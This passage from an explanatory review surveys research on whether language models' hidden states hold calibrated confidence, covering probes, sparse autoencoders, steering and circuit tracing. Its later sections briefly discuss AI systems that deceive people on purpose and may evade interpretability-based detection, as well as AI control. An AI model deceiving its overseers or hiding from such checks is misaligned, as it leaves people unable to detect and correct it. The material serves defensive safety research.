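Real fitting takes many such steps, and real hidden states are much longer. Each one in Qwen3-14B, an open model that Xi and colleagues used, has 5,120 numbers. A probe with that many weights can fit chance patterns in the training data, so researchers add a penalty for large weights and choose its strength using the validation questions. They can also train a second probe on shuffled grades to measure how much it can fit by chance. When Azaria and Mitchell did this, their classifier matched 62.5% of the shuffled training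 labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones.

This loss also favors calibration. It is lowest when $p$ equals the share of right answers among similar hidden states. If the penalty excludes $b$, the fitted probe's average probability on the training questions also equals the model's accuracy on them. Neither property is guaranteed on a new set of questions where the model is right much less often.

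### Early evidence, 2022 to 2025

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. They added an output to the network for this prediction and retrained the whole network with it. Unlike probing a frozen model, this retraining could have created a signal that was not there before.

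On new trivia questions, the predictions of their largest model, with 52 billion weights, were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other kinds of task, the probabilities were often far off, mostly too low, but they did change appropriately with context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that its answer would be correct. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the prediction to 78%.

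The extra output might only have learned how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models with the same architecture but different training text, and compared their confidence on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model was more confident on average about the questions it got right (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other). So some of the signal was specific to the model, but the difference was small. At about the same time, Lin, Hilton and Evans presented evidence that GPT-3 relied on representations from its original training to give calibrated confidence on new kinds of question.

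Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and recorded a language model's hidden states as it processed each one. Without changing the model's weights, they trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using the hidden states from five topics, then tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, this classifier labeled 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%, and prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the sentences, with a few examples, gave 54%.

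The classifier also correctly ranked two statements that the model's own word probabilities ranked the wrong way round. OPT-6.7b assigns "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the shorter phrase so often. The classifier gave the first statement a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance.

A confidence signal has to work on a model's own claims, which are harder to judge than sentences someone else wrote. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, accuracy from the hidden states was at best 64%, or 71% with a threshold adjusted on some of those sentences. GPT-4, a stronger model that saw only the text, labeled 84% correctly.

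Training on grades requires a known right answer for every question. Kossen and colleagues avoided this by training probes to predict *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To compute it, they sample ten answers, put those with the same meaning into one group, and write $p_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0. Eight for Paris, one for Lyon and one for Nice have an entropy of 0.64. The probe learns to tell high entropy from low using the hidden state from a single answer, or even the hidden state just before the answer begins. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, while computing the entropy itself makes each query take five to ten times as much.

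Kossen and colleagues found that these probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness grades, but did not match sampling methods, which need more compute. Semantic entropy measures how consistent the model's outputs are, so these probes also miss mistakes that the model repeats every time.

Other researchers reported in 2024 and 2025 that simple probes can predict whether a model's answer is correct. One much-cited example is *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues. Xi and colleagues note that most of this evidence came from models that answer without reasoning first, and that it mostly concerned how well probes rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It was less clear whether answers that a probe rated 80% likely to be correct were right about 80% of the time.

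### A probe compared with stated confidence

Xi and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained the probes on answers to 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and used separate TriviaQA questions to choose the layer, which for Qwen3-14B was layer 24 of 40. They read the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. Another language model graded the answers, and people who reviewed a sample of 200 found one clear grading error.

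The test used 1,000 questions from each of four collections, with ten answers per question. Only TriviaQA had supplied training data. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
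| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The probe also had lower ECE, higher AUROC and a lower Brier score in every comparison for Ministral-3-8B. This is the best direct evidence for the view because it covers both ranking and calibration and includes three question sets the probe was not trained on.

The SimpleQA row is less impressive than it looks because the model gets almost everything wrong there, so any signal that stays low will have a low ECE. The probe's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.076, worse than the score of about 0.06 from always giving 7% confidence. The probe's confidence was correctly low overall, but it did little to separate the few questions the model could answer from the rest. For Ministral-3-8B, the probe's AUROC on SimpleQA was only 0.63. The probe did better on TriviaQA, where its Brier score for Qwen3-14B was 0.081, compared with 0.197 for a constant signal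 at the model's average accuracy.

The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of graded answers, while the stated confidence had not been fitted to any. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA answers to rescale the stated confidence, its ECE on TriviaQA dropped to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain anything extra. The evidence is that rescaling left the AUROC of the stated confidence on TriviaQA at 0.83, and that its average ECE on the other three collections was still 0.274 after rescaling, against 0.056 for the probe.

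How well calibrated a probe is on unfamiliar questions depends partly on luck. Forty versions of the Qwen3-14B probe, with different layers and settings, did almost equally well on the TriviaQA validation questions, so nobody could have used those results to tell which would be best calibrated on other datasets. The worst had an ECE of 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.079 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.078 and 0.014 for the chosen probe. All forty were still far better calibrated than the raw stated confidence.

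Xi and colleagues limit their claims to short factual and multiple-choice questions on models of up to 14 billion weights. The probe is much weaker at choosing among several answers to the same question, and it does not detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

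### Training a model to state the probe's score

Most users cannot run a probe because companies rarely release hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to train a model to write better confidence numbers.

The researchers had the reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, answer each TriviaQA training question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and the probe scored every response. A program then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentioned it. In one response, the model had answered with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The edit kept the wrong answer but lowered the confidence to 66%. Another language model filtered out responses whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely" next to 35%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B-Base,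 the model before its reasoning training, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

The resulting model needs no probe. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, down from 0.178 for the original reasoning model, and an average of 0.113 on the other three collections, down from 0.542. Average AUROC on those three rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same training with the original numbers gave an ECE of 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new numbers. Using the average probe score of all 20 responses to a question, instead of a separate score for each, reduced the ECE slightly, to 0.099.

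A comparison with another set of training labels may be more informative about the hidden states. For each training question, the researchers also counted how many of the model's 20 answers were right. This share was a more accurate estimate of the model's success rate on that question than the probe's score. But a model trained to state the share had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.227 on the other collections, twice that of the model trained to state the probe's score.

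Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier for a model to learn than measured success rates. A probe's score depends only on the hidden state, so the model can learn to compute something similar for new questions. The measured success rate also varies for reasons that the hidden state does not reflect, and the model can only memorize that variation question by question. Xi and colleagues describe this explanation as likely but not established. If it is right, a model learns to report confidence most easily when the information is already in its hidden states, much as the view predicts.

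ConfTuner, an earlier method, gets similar results without a probe by training the final confidence number directly on graded answers. In the same test, it had an ECE of 0.125, only slightly worse than the 0.113 from probe scores, and a better AUROC, at 0.815. But its confidence numbers were less consistent. Among responses that also mentioned a confidence level during the reasoning, the final number differed from that level by more than 20 points in 28% of cases with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% with probe scores.

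Training a model to state its confidence might also change the hidden states that the probe reads. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* leaves open whether such training would improve or degrade the internal signal.

### A signal before the reasoning starts

The forecasting paper comes from Eternis and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The main model it studies is Eternis's own Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which is given a few news articles and answers questions about future events. Its answers are right about 37% of the time, but its stated confidence averages about 50%.

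Probes that read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Because no answer exists at that point, these probes can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. Reasoning changed little in a larger model from the same family. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence with and without reasoning had a correlation of 0.90. For this kind of task, a developer could identify doubtful questions before generating a long answer. Such an early reading might be less useful on problems where the answer depends more on the written reasoning.

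The forecasting probes use the hidden states of many tokens, which have to be combined, or *pooled*, into one summary. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of the $N$ tokens. The researchers compared three methods:

- *Mean pooling* averages the rows.
- *Attention pooling* takes a weighted average, $X^\top \text{softmax}(Xq)$, where training sets the vector $q$ and so decides which tokens count most.
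- *Covariance pooling* computes $\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$, where training sets the matrices $L$ and $R$. This records how pairs of learned features vary together across the text.

Attention probes separated right from wrong forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes separated them about as well and were much better calibrated. Both kinds of probe used the same hidden states, so the difference in calibration came from the probes. Any claim that hidden states contain "calibrated confidence" therefore depends partly on the choice of probe.

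The selected covariance probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But both were about equally good for ranking this model's forecasts, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The stated confidence was wrong only in scale. For example, when the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The paper compares the probe with the raw stated numbers, and rescaling them might have closed much of the gap in ECE.

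Results from general-purpose models support the view more strongly. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.691 and 0.255 for stated confidence, and its ranking advantage remained after the researchers removed responses that included a probability in the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe showed a similar gain in calibration, but its gain in ranking was no longer statistically clear after the researchers excluded responses in which the model had already drafted an answer.

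The paper also describes probes as lie detectors, based on another experiment in which the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt and measured how far the stated probability moved. It moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In 78.5% of the 107 cases, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability. This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced a forecast, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain something the stated confidence lacks, because the stated probability moved too.

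### Actions and intermediate steps

An agent needs confidence in its actions as well as its answers. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, studied tool calls, the commands that a model sends to other programs. A wrong command might look up the wrong tennis player or delete every file on a computer, so the confidence an agent needs depends on what a mistake would cost. If a correct call is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and doing nothing is worth 0, the agent should act when

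$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, acting is worthwhile only when confidence is above 50%. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

The method uses the logit lens instead of an ordinary probe. It reads a draft of the command from each layer and measures how similar each draft is to the final command. The idea is that a command that takes shape gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few. A small classifier combines these similarities with the model's token probability.

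For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced a smoothed version of ECE from 0.184 for the raw token probability to 0.037. Rescaling the token probability alone reduced it to 0.039, so the intermediate layers added almost nothing to calibration. But agents that used those layers made better decisions about when to act, gaining significantly more from their tool calls than agents that used rescaled token probabilities. The advantage grew as mistakes became more serious.

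Agents also build on their own earlier steps, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems given to small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. For every model, a probe could tell the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98. It still reached at least 0.91 on types of error missing from its training data, such as a wrong unit or an off-by-one result. The models' text gave almost no sign of the errors. Four of the five model variants never expressed any doubt, and when asked for a confidence score, the models used only the extremes of the scale, with similar error rates at both ends.

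The probe detected planted errors, as the view predicts, but it could not tell which of them would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step. The probe then flagged an error in only 32% to 39% of cases, down from 96% to 100%, but the model's accuracy did not improve to match.

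The result shows that a probe can detect planted errors almost perfectly, which sounds like evidence that the model knows it has gone wrong, and still be useless for estimating whether the answer is right. The hidden states could still contain a signal of failure, since the researchers trained the probe to recognize planted errors rather than wrong final answers. There were probably also few failures to learn from, because the planted errors reduced accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points in most of the models.

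## The view that the mechanism behind the signal must be understood

Some interpretability researchers expect surprises like the one in Goel and colleagues' study from any probe, however high its AUROC. Fitting a probe only finds a pattern in the hidden states that correlated with right answers in the training data. That pattern may be an estimate of the model's own reliability or a habit of phrasing, and the two can score equally well until the questions change. On this view, people should not rely on a confidence signal until they know what computation produces it, because they cannot otherwise tell where it will fail.

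*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives an example of how a good score can mislead. Kazei recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, just before the first word of each reply. A probe could tell questions the model was about to decline from questions it was about to get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.94. Kazei then ran the probe's weights through the network's final step, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". The model's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe was largely detecting the first word of the coming reply rather than what the model knows. It could stop working if a later version of the model declined in other words.

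People trust many instruments because of their record, even when they cannot explain how the instruments work. But a record covers only the kinds of question in the sample, and when errors are rare, it takes hundreds of checked outputs to build, as in Lijo's example. Knowing the mechanism could, in principle, support predictions about questions nobody has tried.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

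To untangle the overlapping concepts in a hidden state, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a version with two steps. The first calculates how active each feature is, and the second adds the active features back together:

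$$a = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx \hat{h} = \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is that feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The function JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it alone. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, the thresholds and the directions to minimize

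$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges $\lambda$ for each one.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the constants are zero, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 times the first direction plus 2.4 times the second. It also equals 3 times the third direction. Both reconstructions are exact, but training favors the second because it uses one feature instead of two. This is how a dictionary can have more features than the hidden state has numbers.

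Unlike a probe, the autoencoder trains without any grades. Researchers label a feature afterward by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and they may still use graded answers to choose which features to look at. A label is only a guess about what the feature does in the network. To test it, researchers use *steering*, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

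$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d_j$$

If changing a feature alters the output as its label predicts, and changes of the same size in random directions do not, the feature probably influences the behavior. A feature can also predict a behavior without influencing it. When Kazei pushed hidden states along the direction of a probe for correct answers, pushing toward "right" and toward "wrong" had much the same effect, and the few answers that changed were mostly on the same handful of borderline questions.

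### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that track whether a model knows about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known names and subtracted how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones.

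A few features in the middle layers separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film title "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", which is not a film.

The researchers tested steering on the chat version of the 2-billion-weight model, using 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers instead changed the weights so that no part of the network could write in that direction. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the steered model answered a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, that the unmodified model had declined.

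Part of the process that leads from a name to a refusal can also be traced. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was well known. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training probably built refusals on an existing mechanism.

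The evidence is causal, but the pushes were about twice as large as the hidden states, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight version and in Llama 3.1 8B. Recognizing a name also does not guarantee a correct answer. In a separate search, Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in an earlier Gemma chat model, leaving out refusals. The best single feature, read before the answer began, separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. On general text, it was most active where information was missing, such as in a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A single feature is easier to interpret than the thousands of weights in Xi and colleagues' probe, but this one gave a weaker signal than the probe did on trivia, as far as results from different models and questions can be compared.

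### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features raise or lower one another's activity and so affect the output. They tested what the graph suggested by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in the original model.

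Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it had no record of such a person. In the graph, the refusal came from "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku wrote "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

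The same circuit can explain a mistake that Haiku made without steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse.

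Advocates of this view want findings like this. If familiarity with the name switches off the refusal, a confidence signal based on the same features should be too high for obscure facts about famous people, and developers could test for that before relying on the signal. But some results did not fit the circuit. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required activations far above their natural level. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

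### A confidence estimate stored after the answer

Both of these mechanisms concern whether a model answers at all. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model rates its confidence after it has answered. The main model tested was Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, a request to choose one of several confidence levels, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its choice.

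The model might work out its confidence at the colon, once the request has arrived. Or it might form an estimate as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later. The line break makes it possible to tell these apart. A language model's hidden states depend only on earlier text, so the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect a request that comes after it. Kumaran and colleagues ran several tests:

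- **Steering.** They took a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases and added it at different places. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break it had no effect.
- **Patching.** This means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then put back one original hidden state at a time. The one at the line break restored part of the confidence, with a peak at layer 25. The one at the colon restored nearly all of it, but only in later layers, where this is unsurprising because the network turns that hidden state directly into the output.
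- **Swaps.** The line break might carry the answer itself and not a judgment of it. So the researchers moved its hidden state from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one and left the question and answer in place. The stated confidence went down, and the opposite swap raised it. Both effects were larger than the disturbance from swaps between two cases with the same confidence.
- **Blocked attention.** Finally, they cut the links through which one position draws on another, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

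| Link that was cut | Outputs that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From colon to question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |
| From colon to line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From line break to answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

The tests suggest that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break in its middle layers and retrieves it at the colon several layers later. The swap experiment seems the most convincing, because it changes the confidence while the question and answer stay the same. The blocking experiment is weaker evidence, because cutting the main link left nearly four-fifths of the outputs unchanged and had no effect with the original, longer prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the information can also travel through the more than a hundred tokens in between, and they describe the stored estimate as the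 dominant route.

They found that the line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights. In Magistral, however, replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

The stored estimate is more than a copy of token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Steering and patching at the position that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation could in principle flag an answer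 as doubtful even if the model had produced it with high probability.

However, this extra information helps explain Gemma's stated confidence, not whether its answers are correct. Average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), so some of what the model adds to token probability could be bias. The experiments show how Gemma arrives at a confidence level, but checking whether that level is reliable still requires graded answers.

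Probes could also read correctness at positions where steering had no effect on stated confidence, including the token right after the line break. This complicates the argument for understanding the mechanism. A probe can evidently use information that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect, so probes are more useful than the mechanism alone would suggest, but knowing how a model forms its stated confidence may not explain what a probe has learned.

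### Before and after the stored estimate

Kumaran and colleagues located where the network evaluates its answer but did not show how it does so. Some of the steps are visible in simpler cases. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads were active when the color and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the reply from yes to no. The researchers had expected the network to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

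The same heads helped tell the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. Again there was no clear sign that the network first calculated the total. It seemed to use features for numbers that are five apart, which fit the 5 but not the 6. A network can apparently check one property of an answer without calculating the answer. If confidence estimates depend on such checks, they should be too high for wrong answers that have the right property. Nobody yet knows how common this is, because Kamath and colleagues studied only a few prompts.

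Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Stolfo and others that identified neurons near the end of the network that adjust how spread out the output probabilities are. Just before it calculates the logits, a language model rescales the hidden state according to its overall size. A neuron that makes the hidden state larger, in a direction that favors no particular token, therefore shrinks all the logits together, much as temperature scaling does with $T$ above 1. The 2024 paper explained how a network can lower its confidence, but not what makes it do so.

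### Asking another model to describe the hidden state

All this work takes a lot of time from specialists. A newer approach trains a language model to describe hidden states in words. An *activation oracle* is a model that takes in the hidden states of a second model, the target, and answers questions about them. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder $k$, the program adds a target hidden state $h_k$ to the oracle's own hidden state $r_k$:

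$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k + s\,\|r_k\|\,\frac{h_k}{\|h_k\|}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $h_k$, and the factor $\|r_k\|$ scales it to the length of the oracle's own hidden state. Normally, $s$ is 1. Steering uses the same arithmetic to change behavior, but the purpose here is to describe the added vector.

An activation oracle answers in ordinary text, and its answers can be wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested whether one can tell when to trust them. The target models had learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without writing it. Four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of cases.

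When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles gave useless numbers on all four models. In two samples from a target hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Output consistency was a better signal. The most common of 20 sampled answers made up 75% of the samples in the first case and 10% in the second. For free-text answers, this consistency was the best-calibrated signal, and five labeled secret words were enough to tune the sampling temperature. With more labeled data, a rescaled token probability was about as good and needed one answer instead of twenty. If the auditor could list the 20 candidates in advance, directly scoring each one was the best way to separate right answers from wrong ones.

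Using one model to explain another brings back the original problem, because someone has to decide when to trust the explanation. The confidence signals that worked for these oracles were also ordinary ones, based on output probabilities or repeated answers, without any account of how the oracle itself works.

Also in May 2026, Anthropic published a related method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method describes hidden states in sentences, without training on human-written explanations. Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce outputs that are themselves complicated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using the method did better than the baselines at finding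 out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. This is evidence that the descriptions help in an investigation, where someone can check a lead that may be false, but an automatic warning on each answer would have to be right much more often.

### How much of the mechanism can researchers see?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including Batkin and Karpathy, come from these successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs trace an approximate copy of the model, and the researchers put the differences between the two into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Because of these nodes, Kamath and colleagues could not find out where Haiku's "correct answer" features come from in a multiple-choice question. A safeguard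 that has to work on every output cannot depend on a method that explains about a quarter of prompts, though a few successful cases may be enough to reveal a general weakness.

Kazei's study raises a different difficulty, because the mechanism was not the same in another model. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features contained a clear refusal feature. Adding that feature's direction to the model's hidden states made a refusal opening the most likely first token on all 30 wrongly answered questions in one test. But only about a third of the replies were real refusals, and making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, gave about the same share. The feature controls how the reply begins and has little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

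Kazei found no marker of invented answers. The features most associated with wrong answers related to topic, phrasing and format. In this model, answering seems to be the default, and a refusal needs a special trigger, such as a question about recent events. Ferrando and colleagues reported the reverse for Gemma 2, as did Lindsey and colleagues for Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B, which declined 97.5% of the recent-events questions it failed to answer correctly, behaves more like those two. Kazei attributes the difference to training after the initial stage. If that is right, researchers would have to recheck the mechanism for each model, and possibly for each new version.

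The negative result comes from one autoencoder at the last layer of a small model, and its reconstruction accounted for only half of the variation in the hidden states. A marker of invention could be in the missing half or in an earlier layer.

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for Gemma-2-9B. It argues that a small set of features drives hallucinations, and it trains a probe on the 100 features, out of 131,072, that most raise the score of the wrong answer compared with the right one. By that measure, a feature for Sydney would count as a cause of hallucination whenever a model wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, although it is harmless in most other sentences. The 100 features may well help to detect errors on similar questions without being a general sign that the model is making something up.

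Google DeepMind, whose researchers had done much of this work, reported weak results from sparse autoencoders in 2025. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability there and co-authored the Gemma 2 study, took part in a public conversation that March, *White-box Methods for AI Control*. He discussed the fading enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders and recent findings that cast doubt on their practical value.

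### Amodei's forecast and Nanda's doubts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they cannot put limits on its errors, and that better interpretability could help set those limits. The long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that finds a wide range of faults in a model, including weaknesses and tendencies to deceive. He was willing to "bet strongly" on a reliable version within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

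Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He worried most that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

Nanda replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which rejects the idea, once held by Nanda, that looking inside a model offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The essay suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". Superposition and the built-in error of the available tools make this standard hard to reach, as does the difficulty of being very sure of a complex property of a complex system in situations nobody can predict. Testing a model from the outside has equally serious problems, so Nanda recommends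 combining many imperfect methods. Interpretability would then be valuable because its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. Nanda held this view with limited confidence, partly because AI systems might themselves transform the research.

The essay is about AI systems that deceive people on purpose, and about future systems much more capable than humans. Honest mistakes are probably easier to detect, since nothing in the model hides them. But the objection about unpredictable situations also applies to honest mistakes, and it challenges the claim that understanding the mechanism would let us predict when a signal will fail.

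Since then, Nanda has moved further from the goal of full understanding. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why the DeepMind team had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering and now judges its work by measurable progress on specific tasks. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and to try complicated ones only if those fail. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized the position as saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the same interview, Nanda called probes "really boring" but said that they work. On confidence signals, this puts Nanda, one of the best-known researchers of mechanisms, close to those who would simply train a probe and test it.

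Anthropic has continued to build tools for reading hidden states, including natural language autoencoders. The deadline for its 2027 goal is now very near, but the studies described here are still far from meeting that goal for confidence. They explain particular refusals and mistakes, but they do not show how often any model's confidence signal will fail on new questions.

Some people think Nanda's change of direction is a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that researchers who judge every method by its score on a task will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods helped anyone understand the model. The post also criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of a hidden state led to a given description, and the describing model can hallucinate. That is a fair criticism of using such descriptions as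 proof, but it does not show that understanding would predict failures better than a large and varied set of test questions. A direct comparison of the two would be more useful than further examples of either.

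## The view that hidden states reflect recall and consistency, not truth

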